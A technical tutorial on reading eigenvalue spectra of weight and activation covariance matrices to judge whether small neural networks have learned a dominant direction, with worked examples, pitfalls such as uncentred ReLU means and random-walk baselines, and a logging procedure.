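# Reading the eigenvalues of weight and activation covariance to find dominant directions in small neural networks

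## Weights, covariance and eigenvalues: the background

An artificial neural network uses weighted sums to turn a list of input numbers into an output, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Even a small network has thousands of weights, too many to read one by one, so researchers often summarise them by treating the weights of one layer as a matrix and computing eigenvalues from it. These eigenvalues measure how much of the total weight lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The same calculation works on the layer's outputs. Often the first eigenvalue is much larger than all the others. Researchers usually take this gap to mean that training has built one dominant direction into the network, and that this direction corresponds to something the network has learned to detect.

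That reading is sometimes right. Judging when it is right takes a little linear algebra.

### A neuron and its direction

The simplest network considered here has D inputs, one hidden layer of N neurons, and an output. Each hidden neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed activation function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the output is a weighted sum of the activations. Many networks also add a constant to each sum, but this doesn't affect what follows.

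The weight matrix W has N rows and D columns, and each row holds the weights of one neuron. For an input x, the product Wx lists all N weighted sums, one per neuron.

A neuron's weights w and an input x are both lists of D numbers, so we can draw them as arrows in the same D-dimensional space. The neuron's weighted sum is |w| |x| cos θ, where θ is the angle between the arrows. Among inputs of equal length, the sum is largest when x points the same way as w, and it is zero when the two are perpendicular. For example, a neuron with weights (3, 1) responds most to positive multiples of (3, 1) and not at all to (1, −3). When many neurons in a layer have weights that point in similar directions, the layer is most sensitive to the direction they share, and eigenvalues are one way to detect this.

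### Covariance, eigenvalues and singular values

The variance of a quantity is its average squared difference from its mean. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their differences from their means. It is positive when they rise and fall together and negative when one rises as the other falls. For D quantities, the covariance matrix S is the D by D table of all these numbers, with the variances on the diagonal.

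Suppose we want the single direction along which the data vary most. For a direction v of length one, the variance along v is vᵀSv. Jolliffe and Cadima (2016), in *Principal component analysis*, show that the v that maximises this quantity must satisfy

Sv = λv.

A vector with this property is an eigenvector of S. Multiplying it by S stretches it by a factor λ but leaves it on the same line. This factor is its eigenvalue, which here equals the variance along v. A D by D covariance matrix has D eigenvalues, and one can always choose perpendicular eigenvectors for them. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, so dividing the first by the sum gives the share of variance along the first direction. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, since v and −v mark the same line.

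For weights, the corresponding input-side matrix is WᵀW, which is D by D. Its entry for inputs j and k adds up, over all neurons, the weight on j times the weight on k. For an input v, the entries of Wv are the N neurons' weighted sums before the activation function, and their squares add up to |Wv|² = vᵀWᵀWv. The first eigenvector of WᵀW is therefore the unit-length input that makes this total largest. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of all squared weights.

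WᵀW is not strictly a covariance, because it is computed without subtracting the average row or dividing by N. Dividing by N would only rescale the eigenvalues, but subtracting the average row can change which direction has the largest eigenvalue. Authors still use the name loosely. *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (Park, Bocchi and colleagues, 2026) uses "weight covariance matrix" for WWᵀ, without subtracting the average and with rows and columns that correspond to neurons rather than inputs.

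The neuron-side matrix WWᵀ is N by N and has the same nonzero eigenvalues as WᵀW. This follows from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes, and another rotation. The stretch factors are the singular values of W, and the squares of the nonzero ones are the nonzero eigenvalues of both matrices. The eigenvectors of WᵀW are directions in the input space, while those of WWᵀ are patterns across neurons. The squaring matters when comparing published plots, because eigenvalues that differ by a factor of nine correspond to singular values that differ by a factor of three.

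### Two neurons worked by hand

Take two inputs and two neurons, with weights (3, 1) and (3, −1). The entries of WᵀW are:

- first input with itself: 3 × 3 + 3 × 3 = 18
- second input with itself: 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2
- first input with second: 3 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = 0

So WᵀW is diag(18, 2), a matrix with 18 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its eigenvectors are the two input axes, with eigenvalues 18 and 2. The squared weights add up to 9 + 1 + 9 + 1 = 20, so 90% of the squared weight lies along the first input. The gap between the eigenvalues, as a ratio, is 18/2 = 9. The singular values are √18 ≈ 4.24 and √2 ≈ 1.41.

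The two neurons point about 18 degrees away from the first input, on opposite sides of it. The dominant direction is a property of the pair, so no single row of W matches it.

The neuron-side matrix has 10 in both diagonal entries and 8 in the other two. Multiplying it by (1, 1) gives (18, 18), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2). The eigenvalues are again 18 and 2, but 18 now belongs to (1, 1), where the two neurons have the same sign, and 2 to (1, −1), where they have opposite signs.

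### Large weights, large variation, and use

A direction with large weights, a direction along which activations vary, and a feature that the network uses are three different things. The two-neuron network can illustrate the differences. Without the activation function, its activations are a₁ = 3x₁ + x₂ and a₂ = 3x₁ − x₂.

The activation covariance depends on the data as well as the weights. If the two inputs vary independently with variances c₁ and c₂, its eigenvalues are 18c₁ and 2c₂. With equal variances, the pattern "both neurons together" has the larger eigenvalue, as it did for the weights. If the second input's variance is more than nine times the first's, the pattern "neurons opposed" has the larger eigenvalue. If the first input never changes, the direction with 90% of the squared weight contributes no variation to the activations.

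If we add an output that subtracts the second activation from the first, it computes a₁ − a₂ = 2x₂, which depends only on the second input. With a sum instead, the output is 6x₁ and depends only on the first. W is the same in both cases, so its spectrum, meaning the list of its eigenvalues, cannot show which input the network uses, because the next layer determines that.

"Feature" is the least settled of these terms. Here it means a property of the input that the network represents and uses. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it more strictly as a geometric structure in activation space that is both predictive of a concept and causally relevant to it. A spectrum cannot establish causal relevance. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists other meanings in current use, namely individual neurons, linear directions, elements of a learned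 dictionary, and components of a circuit.

In the simplest case, a feature corresponds to one direction. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes the underlying hypothesis that a layer's activation vector is a sum of fixed feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength in the input. Projecting the activation vector onto a feature's direction measures that strength. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction, where a large projection means that the model represents the input as strongly involving fur. Unlike eigenvectors, feature directions need not be perpendicular under this hypothesis, and there can be more of them than dimensions. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions is said to be in superposition, and its feature directions cannot all be perpendicular.

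### From a gap to a feature

Two conclusions are drawn from a first eigenvalue far larger than the second, and they need different evidence. The first is that the layer has one dominant direction, and the second is that this direction is a feature the network has learned.

Random weights also have a largest eigenvalue, so the gap is evidence of a dominant direction only if it exceeds what randomness produces and is not a by-product of how the analyst built the matrix. Calling that direction a feature is a further claim about what the network does with its input. As the two-neuron case shows, this claim cannot be established by identifying the direction, however carefully that is done.

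Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) make the clearest published case for treating a dominant eigenvector as a feature, in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*. They call WᵀW the "neural feature matrix", although they also call a layer's outputs its features. Their conjecture, the Neural Feature Ansatz, is that WᵀW is proportional to a D by D matrix built from the gradients of the network's output with respect to the layer's input. Each gradient describes how much the output would change if each input number changed slightly. The matrix is the gradient multiplied by its own transpose, averaged over the training examples. If the conjecture holds, the first eigenvector of WᵀW is also the direction to which the output is most sensitive, and treating it as a feature seems considerably safer.

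On four face-classification tasks, such as detecting a smile or a necktie, the correlation between the two matrices in the first layer ranged from 0.970 to 0.998, and their top eigenvectors looked the same. Across 121 tasks on tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. In the tabular experiments, however, the first layer was initialized near zero, and the initial weights were subtracted before computing WᵀW. Without these steps, the raw matrix from an ordinary training run will probably match less closely.

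The subtracting two-neuron network violates the conjecture badly. Its output has gradient (0, 2) everywhere, so the averaged matrix is diag(0, 4), while WᵀW is diag(18, 2). But nobody trained that network. If its hidden layer had been trained with weight decay, a common rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, the weight of 3 that both neurons place on the first input would have shrunk away, because no error signal would have counteracted the decay. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025) make a similar but more general argument in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*. They derive an exact formula for WᵀW in networks trained with weight decay until the weights stop changing, and use it to explain why the conjecture usually holds. They also construct training settings in which the conjecture is provably false and its predictions are nearly uncorrelated with the actual weights.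 Because of these exceptions, a feature inferred using the conjecture is a reasonable hypothesis that still needs testing.

In Park and colleagues' theory, a network forms an informative representation when an isolated eigenvalue detaches from the continuous band that random weights produce and its eigenvector begins to align with the signal in the data. An isolated eigenvalue doesn't guarantee this alignment, since their analysis includes a regime of large training steps in which isolated eigenvalues unrelated to the signal can appear.

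### Where the method comes from

The underlying technique is principal component analysis, developed by Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in the 1930s. It replaces a set of measurements with the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, ordered by eigenvalue. Statisticians learned early that the first component can be real and still not be the one they were looking for. Jolliffe and Cadima give an example with nine measurements on 88 fossil teeth of an early mammal. The first component, which accounts for 78.8% of the variation, is overall size. The second, which accounts for 16.7%, is an aspect of shape, and it contains the distinction that suggested more than one species in the sample.

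The study of network training first used the eigenvalues of the input covariance. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla (1991), in *Eigenvalues of covariance matrices*, computed how long a simple network takes to learn, and their companion paper, *Second Order Properties of Error Surfaces*, sets out the argument for a single neuron without an activation function. The curvature of the error along each eigenvector of the input covariance equals the eigenvalue λ. With step size η, the remaining error in the weights along that direction is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at every step, so learning it takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps. If the eigenvalues are 18 and 2, a step size of 1/18 learns the first direction in one step, while the second needs about nine. They used the uncentred covariance and found that inputs with a non-zero mean produce one isolated eigenvalue that grows with the number of inputs, even when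 the inputs are independent of one another and there is no structure to learn.

Martin and Mahoney (2018) later studied the weights themselves. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, they computed the spectrum of WᵀW/N for layers of large pre-trained image classifiers and of small networks they trained themselves. They compared each spectrum with random matrix theory's prediction for untrained weights, and in the small networks a few eigenvalues lay clearly outside the predicted range. The field adopted much of its current vocabulary of bulk and outliers through work like this.

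### Why small networks

Part of the appeal is that small networks take little compute to analyze and retrain. One of Martin and Mahoney's test networks has hidden layers of 512 neurons, so the weight matrix between two of them has 262,144 entries and 512 eigenvalues. An ordinary computer can find all the eigenvalues quickly enough to repeat the calculation throughout training, and researchers can retrain the network many times to see what varies from run to run.

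The better reason to use small networks is that the right answer is sometimes known independently of the spectrum. Experimenters can build it in, as Park and colleagues do when they train a "student" matrix to imitate a "teacher" built from a single direction. They can then check directly whether the student's first eigenvector matches that direction. The task can also determine the answer. In the sparse parity problems that Boix-Adsera and colleagues use, the label depends on the product of two, three or four inputs out of 50, so any direction that puts much weight on the other inputs is wrong. In a few cases researchers have worked out the learned algorithm from the weights, as Neel Nanda and co-workers did for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock). Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, largely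 followed that set-up to study grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. They saw the weights collapse onto a few directions at the same moment, and they note that the solution Nanda's group had described already implies such a collapse.

Yunis and colleagues point out that work on such tasks typically relies on synthetic data, very small models and particular training settings. They found that the collapse onto a few directions was much less obvious in larger networks. Recovering a planted direction is a fair test of a method, but it does not show that networks trained on real data contain a dominant direction.

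## Choosing the matrix and computing its eigenvalues during training

A layer has several spectra, and one can show a dominant direction when another does not. An analyst has to decide whether to use weights or activations, whether to describe the layer by its inputs or its neurons, whether to subtract a mean, and whether to study one checkpoint (the weights saved at a single training step) or the path of the weights through training.

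### Input side or neuron side

WᵀW and WWᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so choosing between them cannot create or remove a gap. Input-side eigenvectors are useful for finding what in the data the layer responds to. Neuron-side eigenvectors let an analyst check directly whether the next layer uses the dominant pattern, because each output of that layer also has one weight per neuron. In the two-neuron network, the dominant pattern (1, 1) is perpendicular to the subtracting output's weights (1, −1), so that output did not respond to it.

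The choice also matters when comparing training runs, because the order of neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Two runs can learn the same neurons in a different order, which shuffles the entries of every neuron-side eigenvector but doesn't change the first layer's input-side eigenvectors. In later layers, the inputs are themselves hidden neurons, so the entries of the input-side eigenvectors can be shuffled too. Bonner Lab's *Comparing latent dimensions of representations and weights* (2023), a tutorial on small image classifiers, finds the rotation that best maps one network's activations onto the other's before comparing eigenvectors. For two networks with different random starting weights, the rotation accounted for 92.2% of the variance in the first hidden layer and 87.5% in the second. Both figures are probably a little high, because the code measures the fit on the same images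 it used to find the rotation.

One singular value decomposition of W gives the eigenvectors of both WᵀW and WWᵀ, so there is rarely a reason to choose between them in advance.

### Subtracting the average row

The two neurons from the worked example have weights (3, 1) and (3, −1), so WᵀW is diag(18, 2) and the top direction is the first input. Subtracting their average row, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the matrix becomes diag(0, 2), or diag(0, 1) after division by N = 2. The top direction is now the second input, although the network is the same.

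The general relation, with m for the average row and W_c for the centred weights, is

WᵀW = W_cᵀW_c + N m mᵀ.

The last term has a single nonzero eigenvalue, N|m|², which here is 2 × 9 = 18. A long enough average row therefore produces a large first eigenvalue by itself. *Large Signal Libraries* (2026), a finance paper whose algebra applies to any such matrix, shows that the mean is the first uncentred eigenvector exactly when it is an eigenvector of the uncentred matrix and its eigenvalue exceeds those of all eigenvectors perpendicular to it. When both conditions hold, centring lowers that eigenvalue by |m|² (once the matrix has been divided by N) and leaves the others unchanged. If the mean is not an eigenvector, centring changes the other eigenvalues and directions too.

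Centring does not always remove a dominant direction. If the neurons were (3, 1) and (−3, 1) instead, WᵀW would still be diag(18, 2), but the average row would be (0, 1), and subtracting it from each row would leave diag(18, 0). The first input keeps its eigenvalue because the two neurons weight it with opposite signs, which cancel in the average. In an untrained layer, the rows average to nearly zero, so centring makes little difference. If the first eigenvalue later stands out only in the uncentred spectrum, most neurons have come to weight the same direction with the same sign.

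Which version to use depends on the question. The uncentred matrix measures the layer's total response to each input direction, including directions shared by all neurons. The centred matrix measures how the neurons differ from one another. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) centred the last weight matrix of several language models, which has one row for each token (a word or word fragment) that the model can output. Each training example pulls the correct token's row towards the model's current internal state and pushes all the other rows away from it, so many rows drift together. The researchers wanted to follow groups of tokens rather than this common drift, so they subtracted the average row at every checkpoint and rescaled what remained.

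### Weights or activations

A layer without an activation function computes y = Wx + b, where b is a list of constants. If Σ is the covariance of its inputs x, the covariance of its outputs is

cov(y) = W Σ Wᵀ.

The constants drop out because adding a constant to an output doesn't change how it varies. When the inputs are uncorrelated and all have variance 1, the input covariance Σ is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to WWᵀ. The weight spectrum is therefore the activation spectrum the layer would have on such inputs. On real data, the activation spectrum also depends on Σ, so the choice of probe inputs (the fixed set on which the analyst runs the network) affects the result, and a gap in the spectrum may come from the data rather than the weights.

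Using the weights requires no data and introduces no sampling error, but they include directions that the inputs never excite. The activations reflect the network's behavior on actual inputs, but estimating their covariance accurately requires enough samples. The two spectra can also have different shapes. In Bonner Lab's image classifier, the activation eigenvalues fell off as a power law, while the first part of the weight spectrum fell off roughly exponentially.

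Once the layer includes an activation function, the formula for cov(y) no longer applies to its outputs, and the analyst has to measure their covariance. Failing to subtract the mean distorts the eigenvalues most in this case. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so each neuron's average output is positive unless the neuron never fires, and the layer's mean vector points into the corner of activation space where no coordinate is negative.

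Consider 100 ReLU units, each fed its own independent standard normal input. There is no structure here to find. Each unit has mean output 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399 and mean squared output 0.5. For two different units, the average product is 0.399² ≈ 0.159. The uncentred matrix of average products therefore has 0.5 in every diagonal entry and 0.159 everywhere else. Its eigenvalues are:

- along the direction (1, 1, …, 1): 0.5 + 99 × 0.159 ≈ 16.3
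- along the other 99 directions: 0.5 − 0.159 ≈ 0.34

With 100 units, the first eigenvalue is about 48 times the second. With 1,000 units it would be about 470 times the second, because the first eigenvalue grows with the width of the layer and the others stay the same. Le Cun, Kanter and Solla had found the same growth for network inputs with a non-zero mean. Subtracting the mean activations makes all 100 eigenvalues equal to 0.34.

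Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, measured this effect in networks at initialization. In theory, the mean direction for ReLU units carries a fraction 1/π, about 32%, of the total squared activation. Measurements for ReLU and several other common activation functions came within 6% of the theory. Activation functions with zero average output, such as tanh, produce no spike. Depth can make the problem much worse. In an untrained 512-layer network whose blocks each added a single ReLU layer's output to a running sum, the means of successive blocks partly lined up and accumulated until the first direction held essentially all of the squared activation. Adding a second weight matrix after the ReLU in each block made the means point in unrelated directions, which reduced the share to 70%.

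The effect persists during training. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) reports that the mean activation vector of a language model aligned most strongly with the first singular direction at training step 10,000, and that the mean component had become more coherent by step 170,000. In such a model, a plot of the uncentred spectrum over training would show the first eigenvalue growing, which would be easy to mistake for a feature forming.

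Analysts should therefore centre activations by default but store the mean vector separately, which takes almost no memory. The mean is part of what the network computes with. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) describes language models in which the component that centring removes largely determines whether a unit is on or off by default. An analyst needs that component to explain why a unit stays off.

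Centring does not stop a single unusual input from dominating the covariance. If 1,000 probe inputs each produce an activation vector of length 1 and one more produces a vector of length 100, that last input contributes 10,000 of the 11,000 total squared length. Its direction therefore holds about 91% of the total, with or without centring. In language models, a few tokens can have enormous activations, and *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves the general result that one sufficiently large token makes the first singular value dominate.

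The effect can account for nearly the whole gap. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the first principal component of the language model GPT-2's activations held 96.66% of the variance over 9,811 tokens. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced this to 3.89%. In another model, Pythia-160M, the same exclusion only reduced the share from 92.41% to 88.16%, so first tokens don't explain the effect in every model. Small networks on clean synthetic data seem less likely to have this problem, but a quick way to check is to remove the few probe inputs with the longest activation vectors and recompute the eigenvalues.

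### One checkpoint or the path through training

The matrices so far describe a network at one moment. It is also possible to write all the weights of a layer, or of the whole network, as one long list w(t), record it at many training steps, and compute the covariance of the weights over time. Haink (2023), in *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, defines its entries as

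C_ij = ⟨w_i w_j⟩ − ⟨w_i⟩⟨w_j⟩,

where the brackets stand for an average over the recorded steps. If the network has p weights, C is p by p, and each eigenvector is a direction in the space of all weights. Its eigenvalue measures how much the weights moved along it.

A gap in the eigenvalues of C shows that training moved the weights consistently in one direction. It doesn't show that the layer responds most strongly to one input direction, which is what WᵀW measures. For example, suppose two neurons start with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training scales both up together to (2, 0) and (0, 2). WᵀW is always a multiple of the identity matrix, so the layer never has a dominant direction. But the flattened weights move along a single line, from (1, 0, 0, 1) to (2, 0, 0, 2), so the first eigenvalue of C accounts for all the variance. Haink found that trained networks mostly keep moving along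 one such direction, the "drift mode", and attributes this to a slow approach to the minimum of the error.

Even consistent movement is hard to infer from the first eigenvalue. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out the path spectrum for weights that learn nothing and only take independent random steps with mean zero. When there are many steps and far more weights than steps, the share of variance on component k is

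6 / (π²k²).

The first component therefore holds roughly 60% of the variance and the second about 15%, a ratio of about 4 even when there is no signal. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the formula closely. The distribution of the steps has little effect on the result, provided their variance is finite and they spread over many more directions than there are steps.

This happens even though the process has no preferred direction, because random steps in a high-dimensional space are almost exactly perpendicular to one another. The inner product of the positions after s and t steps therefore depends only on the steps they share, so it is proportional to the smaller of s and t. This pattern is the same for every such walk, and its eigenvectors, plotted against time, are cosine waves. The first is half a wave, at one extreme when the walk starts and at the other when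 it ends. A walk accumulates its steps, so it ends up far from where it began, and that displacement dominates the variance.

The cosine waves can also be misleading. A plot of the first component against the second traces a smooth arc, and plots of higher components show loops that look like organised motion. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte et al., 2024) discusses such "phantom oscillations" as a known pitfall of principal component analysis that can appear whenever the observations vary smoothly over time or space.

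Real training differs from a random walk mostly in the first component. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the weights of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, over 150,000 training steps. The variances of the later components generally matched those of a random walk, but the variance of the first was larger, especially near the end of training, as it would be for a random walk with a steady drift added. The right baseline for a path spectrum is therefore a ratio of 4 between the first and second eigenvalues, and any excess over 4 is evidence of drift. This baseline assumes checkpoints at equal intervals. For any other spacing, it is safest to simulate a random walk, record it at the same steps, and compute its spectrum.

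*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026) uses the changes in the weights instead of their positions. It stacks the last K updates w(t+1) − w(t), typically 10 to 30, as the rows of a matrix X. The p by p matrix XᵀX is far too large to store, but XXᵀ is only K by K and has the same nonzero eigenvalues. If the updates are independent noise, they are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, so all K eigenvalues are almost the same, with a relative spread of order √(K/p). For 10 updates to a layer of 262,144 weights, that is below 1%. The ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the second largest is therefore close to 1, whereas the same noise gives a ratio of 4 when the analyst uses positions.

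That baseline fails if the optimizer uses momentum, where each update includes a fraction of the previous one. Successive updates then resemble each other even when the gradients (the directions in which the error changes fastest) are pure noise. With the common momentum setting of 0.9 and a window of 10 updates, pure noise gives a first eigenvalue that is about 73% of the total and about five times the second. Weight decay also pushes the weights in a consistent direction. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) reports that weight decay supplied nearly all of the leading update direction in two networks when they began to generalise.

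The window length also needs testing. In *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (2026), a detector based on these eigenvalues separated three runs that grokked from three control runs when the window held 20 or 30 updates. With 5 or 10 updates, it raised a false alarm in all three controls.

*Performing an SVD on a time-series matrix of gradient updates*, an informal post about a small digit classifier, compares its count of large singular values with the wrong baseline. Its author recorded the gradient at each of roughly 2,000 steps, but the full decomposition crashed the computer, so the analysis used random samples of 400 steps. On average, 92.5 singular values exceeded a tenth of the largest. The post compares this with about 2,000, the number its author expected if nothing interesting was happening. But a matrix with 400 columns has at most 400 nonzero singular values, so the count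 is about a quarter of the maximum, not the 5% the comparison suggests. A commenter added that if the mean isn't subtracted, the first component is probably just the mean.

### A logging procedure

The following steps compute the weight and activation spectra of a small network. N is the number of neurons in the layer, and n is the number of probe inputs.

```
choose a probe set of n inputs and save it
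train the network, saving the weights at
    step 0, log-spaced steps, and some evenly spaced steps

for each saved step and each layer:
    W = weights in double precision
        (convolution: one row per filter)
    m = average row of W
    U, s, V    = SVD(W)        # eigenvalues of WᵀW: s²
    Uc, sc, Vc = SVD(W - m)    # weight covariance: sc² / N

    A = layer outputs on the probe set, one row per input
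    a = average row of A
    e, Q = eigenvalues and eigenvectors of (A - a)ᵀ(A - a) / n

    store s, sc, e, m, a
    store the leading columns of U, V, Vc, Q
```

The checkpoint at step 0 records the layer before training. Fresh random weights from the same distribution can serve as a comparison for the spectrum, as they do in Bonner Lab's code. But subtracting the initialization, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did in their tabular experiments, requires the saved starting weights.

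With logarithmic spacing, each saved step is a fixed multiple of the one before, which puts many checkpoints early in training, when networks often change fastest. In the Pythia language models, He and colleagues found that the output matrices reorganized between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. A hundred evenly spaced checkpoints would put only one in that window, while spacing by a factor of 1.2 puts five or six there. But logarithmically spaced checkpoints are far apart late in training. Near step 10,000, a factor of 1.2 leaves about 2,000 steps between them, enough to miss a sudden transition like those in grokking. A second, evenly spaced set of checkpoints covers this later period.

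Measuring at too few checkpoints can reverse a conclusion. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked how widely activations spread over the available directions. The spread collapsed early in training, then grew two- to threefold, then shrank again, while the error fell almost steadily. Two checkpoints could show either growth or shrinkage, depending on when they were taken.

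Li and colleagues used 15,000 text sequences for all their measurements, and the trends held when they varied the number of sequences, their length and the dataset. The probe set should stay fixed because, if the inputs change between checkpoints, a change in the activation spectrum may come from the data. The analyst should also turn off dropout, which randomly sets neuron outputs to zero during training, and record whether the activations come from before or after the activation function.

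The eigenvectors belong in the log with the eigenvalues because the dominant direction can change completely while the eigenvalues stay the same. If WᵀW goes from diag(18, 2) to diag(2, 18), for example, the eigenvalues are still 18 and 2, but the first eigenvector turns through 90 degrees. The overlap between the first eigenvectors of successive checkpoints, measured as the squared cosine of the angle between them, detects this change and doesn't depend on their arbitrary signs. A low overlap means little when the first two eigenvalues are nearly equal, because tiny changes in the matrix can then rotate the eigenvectors freely within the plane they span. Comparing the planes makes more sense in that case.

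A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and its weights form a four-dimensional array of filters, input channels, height and width. Bonner Lab's code flattens each filter into one row, so the columns correspond to the values in an image patch. For the activations, it treats every position in the image as a separate sample, which gives a covariance matrix with one row and one column per filter. Other ways of flattening the array produce different eigenvalues, so any description of the results should state which one was used.

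For small networks, double precision takes little extra compute and reduces rounding error. Single-precision numbers carry about seven significant digits, which can be too few when the mean is large and the variation is small. If an activation has mean 1,000 and variance 1, its mean square is 1,000,001. Single-precision numbers of that size are 1/16 apart, so computing the variance as the mean square minus the squared mean can be off by several percent, even before any error from adding up the samples. The procedure above avoids most of this error by subtracting the mean first, but it requires holding all the activations in memory. For larger probe sets, Bonner Lab's code adds up the products batch by batch, and the batch size doesn't affect the result. The code as written computes the uncentred matrix, and centring it requires accumulating the average activations too.

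Decomposing these matrices usually takes little time and memory. A 512 by 512 weight matrix takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary laptop, as does the activation covariance of 512 neurons over 10,000 inputs once the activations are available. A hundred checkpoints of a network with a few such layers should take minutes, and each saved copy of a layer needs about 2 megabytes in double precision. Forming a path covariance directly takes far more memory, about 550 gigabytes for the 262,144 weights of that one layer. With 100 checkpoints, the equivalent 100 by 100 matrix of inner products takes almost no storage. For ResNet-50-v2, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein first projected the 25 million parameters onto 30,000 random directions.

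### Summarising a spectrum in one number

A plot of the full spectrum is the best record, but following it over training usually requires a single number per checkpoint. For eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … there are four common ones:

- **First-to-second ratio:** λ₁/λ₂.
- **Share of the trace:** λ₁ divided by the sum of all eigenvalues. (The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, which equals that sum.)
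- **Participation ratio:** (Σλ)²/Σλ², which equals k when k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero.
- **Effective rank:** exp(−Σ p ln p), where p is each eigenvalue's share of the total. It also equals k in that case, but gives more weight to small eigenvalues.

A spectrum with one eigenvalue of 10 and nine of 1 has a ratio of 10. Its trace is 19, so the largest eigenvalue's share is 10/19 ≈ 0.53. The squared eigenvalues add up to 109, so the participation ratio is 19²/109 ≈ 3.3. The table compares this spectrum with three others that match it on at least one measure.

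| Eigenvalues | Ratio | Share of trace | Participation ratio | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, then nine of 1 | 10 | 0.53 | 3.3 | 5.7 |
| 10, 9 | 1.1 | 0.53 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6, 6, 6, 1 | 1 | 0.32 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| 10, then 999 of 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 926 | 986 |

The ratio depends only on the first two eigenvalues. It is 10 in the last row even though the first direction holds only 1% of the total, and it cannot detect a pair of equally dominant directions. The share of the trace does not show whether there is a gap between the first eigenvalue and the rest. A share of 0.53 can come from one eigenvalue far larger than nine others or from two that are almost equal. Some papers report the inverse of this share as the stable rank.

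One dominant direction over a low background can have the same participation ratio as three equal directions with near-zero eigenvalues elsewhere. The participation ratio also doesn't show which directions are involved. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) makes this point about IsoScore*, a measure of unevenness built on the same quantity. For detecting a single dominant direction, the eigenvalue ratio and the share together are more useful than either measure that counts dimensions.

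Another problem with effective rank is that papers use the name for two different quantities. Li and colleagues compute p from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, while Everett and *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) compute it from singular values. All three cite the same 2007 paper by Roy and Vetterli. In the first row's spectrum, the first of ten eigenvalues is ten times the next. The effective rank is 5.7 when computed from the eigenvalues and 9.0 when computed from the singular values, because taking square roots shrinks the first direction's lead. The second value makes the spectrum look almost evenly spread over the ten dimensions.

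When more than one direction may be dominant, some authors look for the largest ratio between successive values anywhere in the spectrum. This ratio can easily fall in the tail, where an eigenvalue of 10⁻⁹ followed by one of 10⁻¹² gives a ratio of 1,000 that reflects only rounding error. For matrices of recent updates, *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) addresses this by multiplying each ratio of successive singular values by the larger value's share of the total.

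## Deciding whether the first eigenvalue exceeds chance

The size of the gap that random weights can produce depends mainly on the shape of the matrix. Random matrix theory gives formulas for large matrices. For small ones, the analyst can generate random matrices and count how many have a gap as large as the observed one.

### Why random weights have unequal eigenvalues

Suppose two neurons have weight vectors of length one, and the cosine of the angle between them is c. Their neuron-side matrix has 1s on the diagonal and c elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1 + c and 1 − c. These are equal only if the vectors are exactly perpendicular, which random vectors almost never are. With 128 inputs, the cosine between two random weight vectors is typically about 1/√128 ≈ 0.09 in size, which gives eigenvalues of roughly 1.09 and 0.91.

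In a larger layer, these small cosines accumulate. Thirty-two neurons form 496 pairs, and the first eigenvector is the pattern across neurons for which the chance alignments add up to the largest total. For N neurons with D inputs, these alignments raise the first eigenvalue above the average of 1 by about 2√(N/D), which is 1 when N = 32 and D = 128. The eigenvalues therefore range from near 0 to about 2, even though the layer has learned nothing.

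### The range that chance produces

The Marchenko–Pastur law makes this estimate exact for large matrices. It assumes that the entries of W are independent, with mean zero and variance σ²/D, which is how many networks start. As N and D grow with the aspect ratio r = N/D fixed, the nonzero eigenvalues of WWᵀ fill a continuous band, the bulk, between two edges:

λ₋ = σ²(1 − √r)² and λ₊ = σ²(1 + √r)².

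When N is no larger than D, their density inside the band is

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πrσ²λ).

For N = 32, D = 128 and σ = 1, the aspect ratio is 0.25 and the bulk runs from 0.25 to 2.25, so even without learning, the top of the bulk is nine times the bottom. The input-side matrix WᵀW has 96 further eigenvalues, all zero.

The edges of the bulk depend strongly on the layer's shape. In a square layer with σ = 1, the bulk runs from 0 to 4, so a first eigenvalue of 3 is consistent with chance. With 8 neurons and 800 inputs, the bulk runs from 0.81 to 1.21, and an eigenvalue of 3 would be far outside it.

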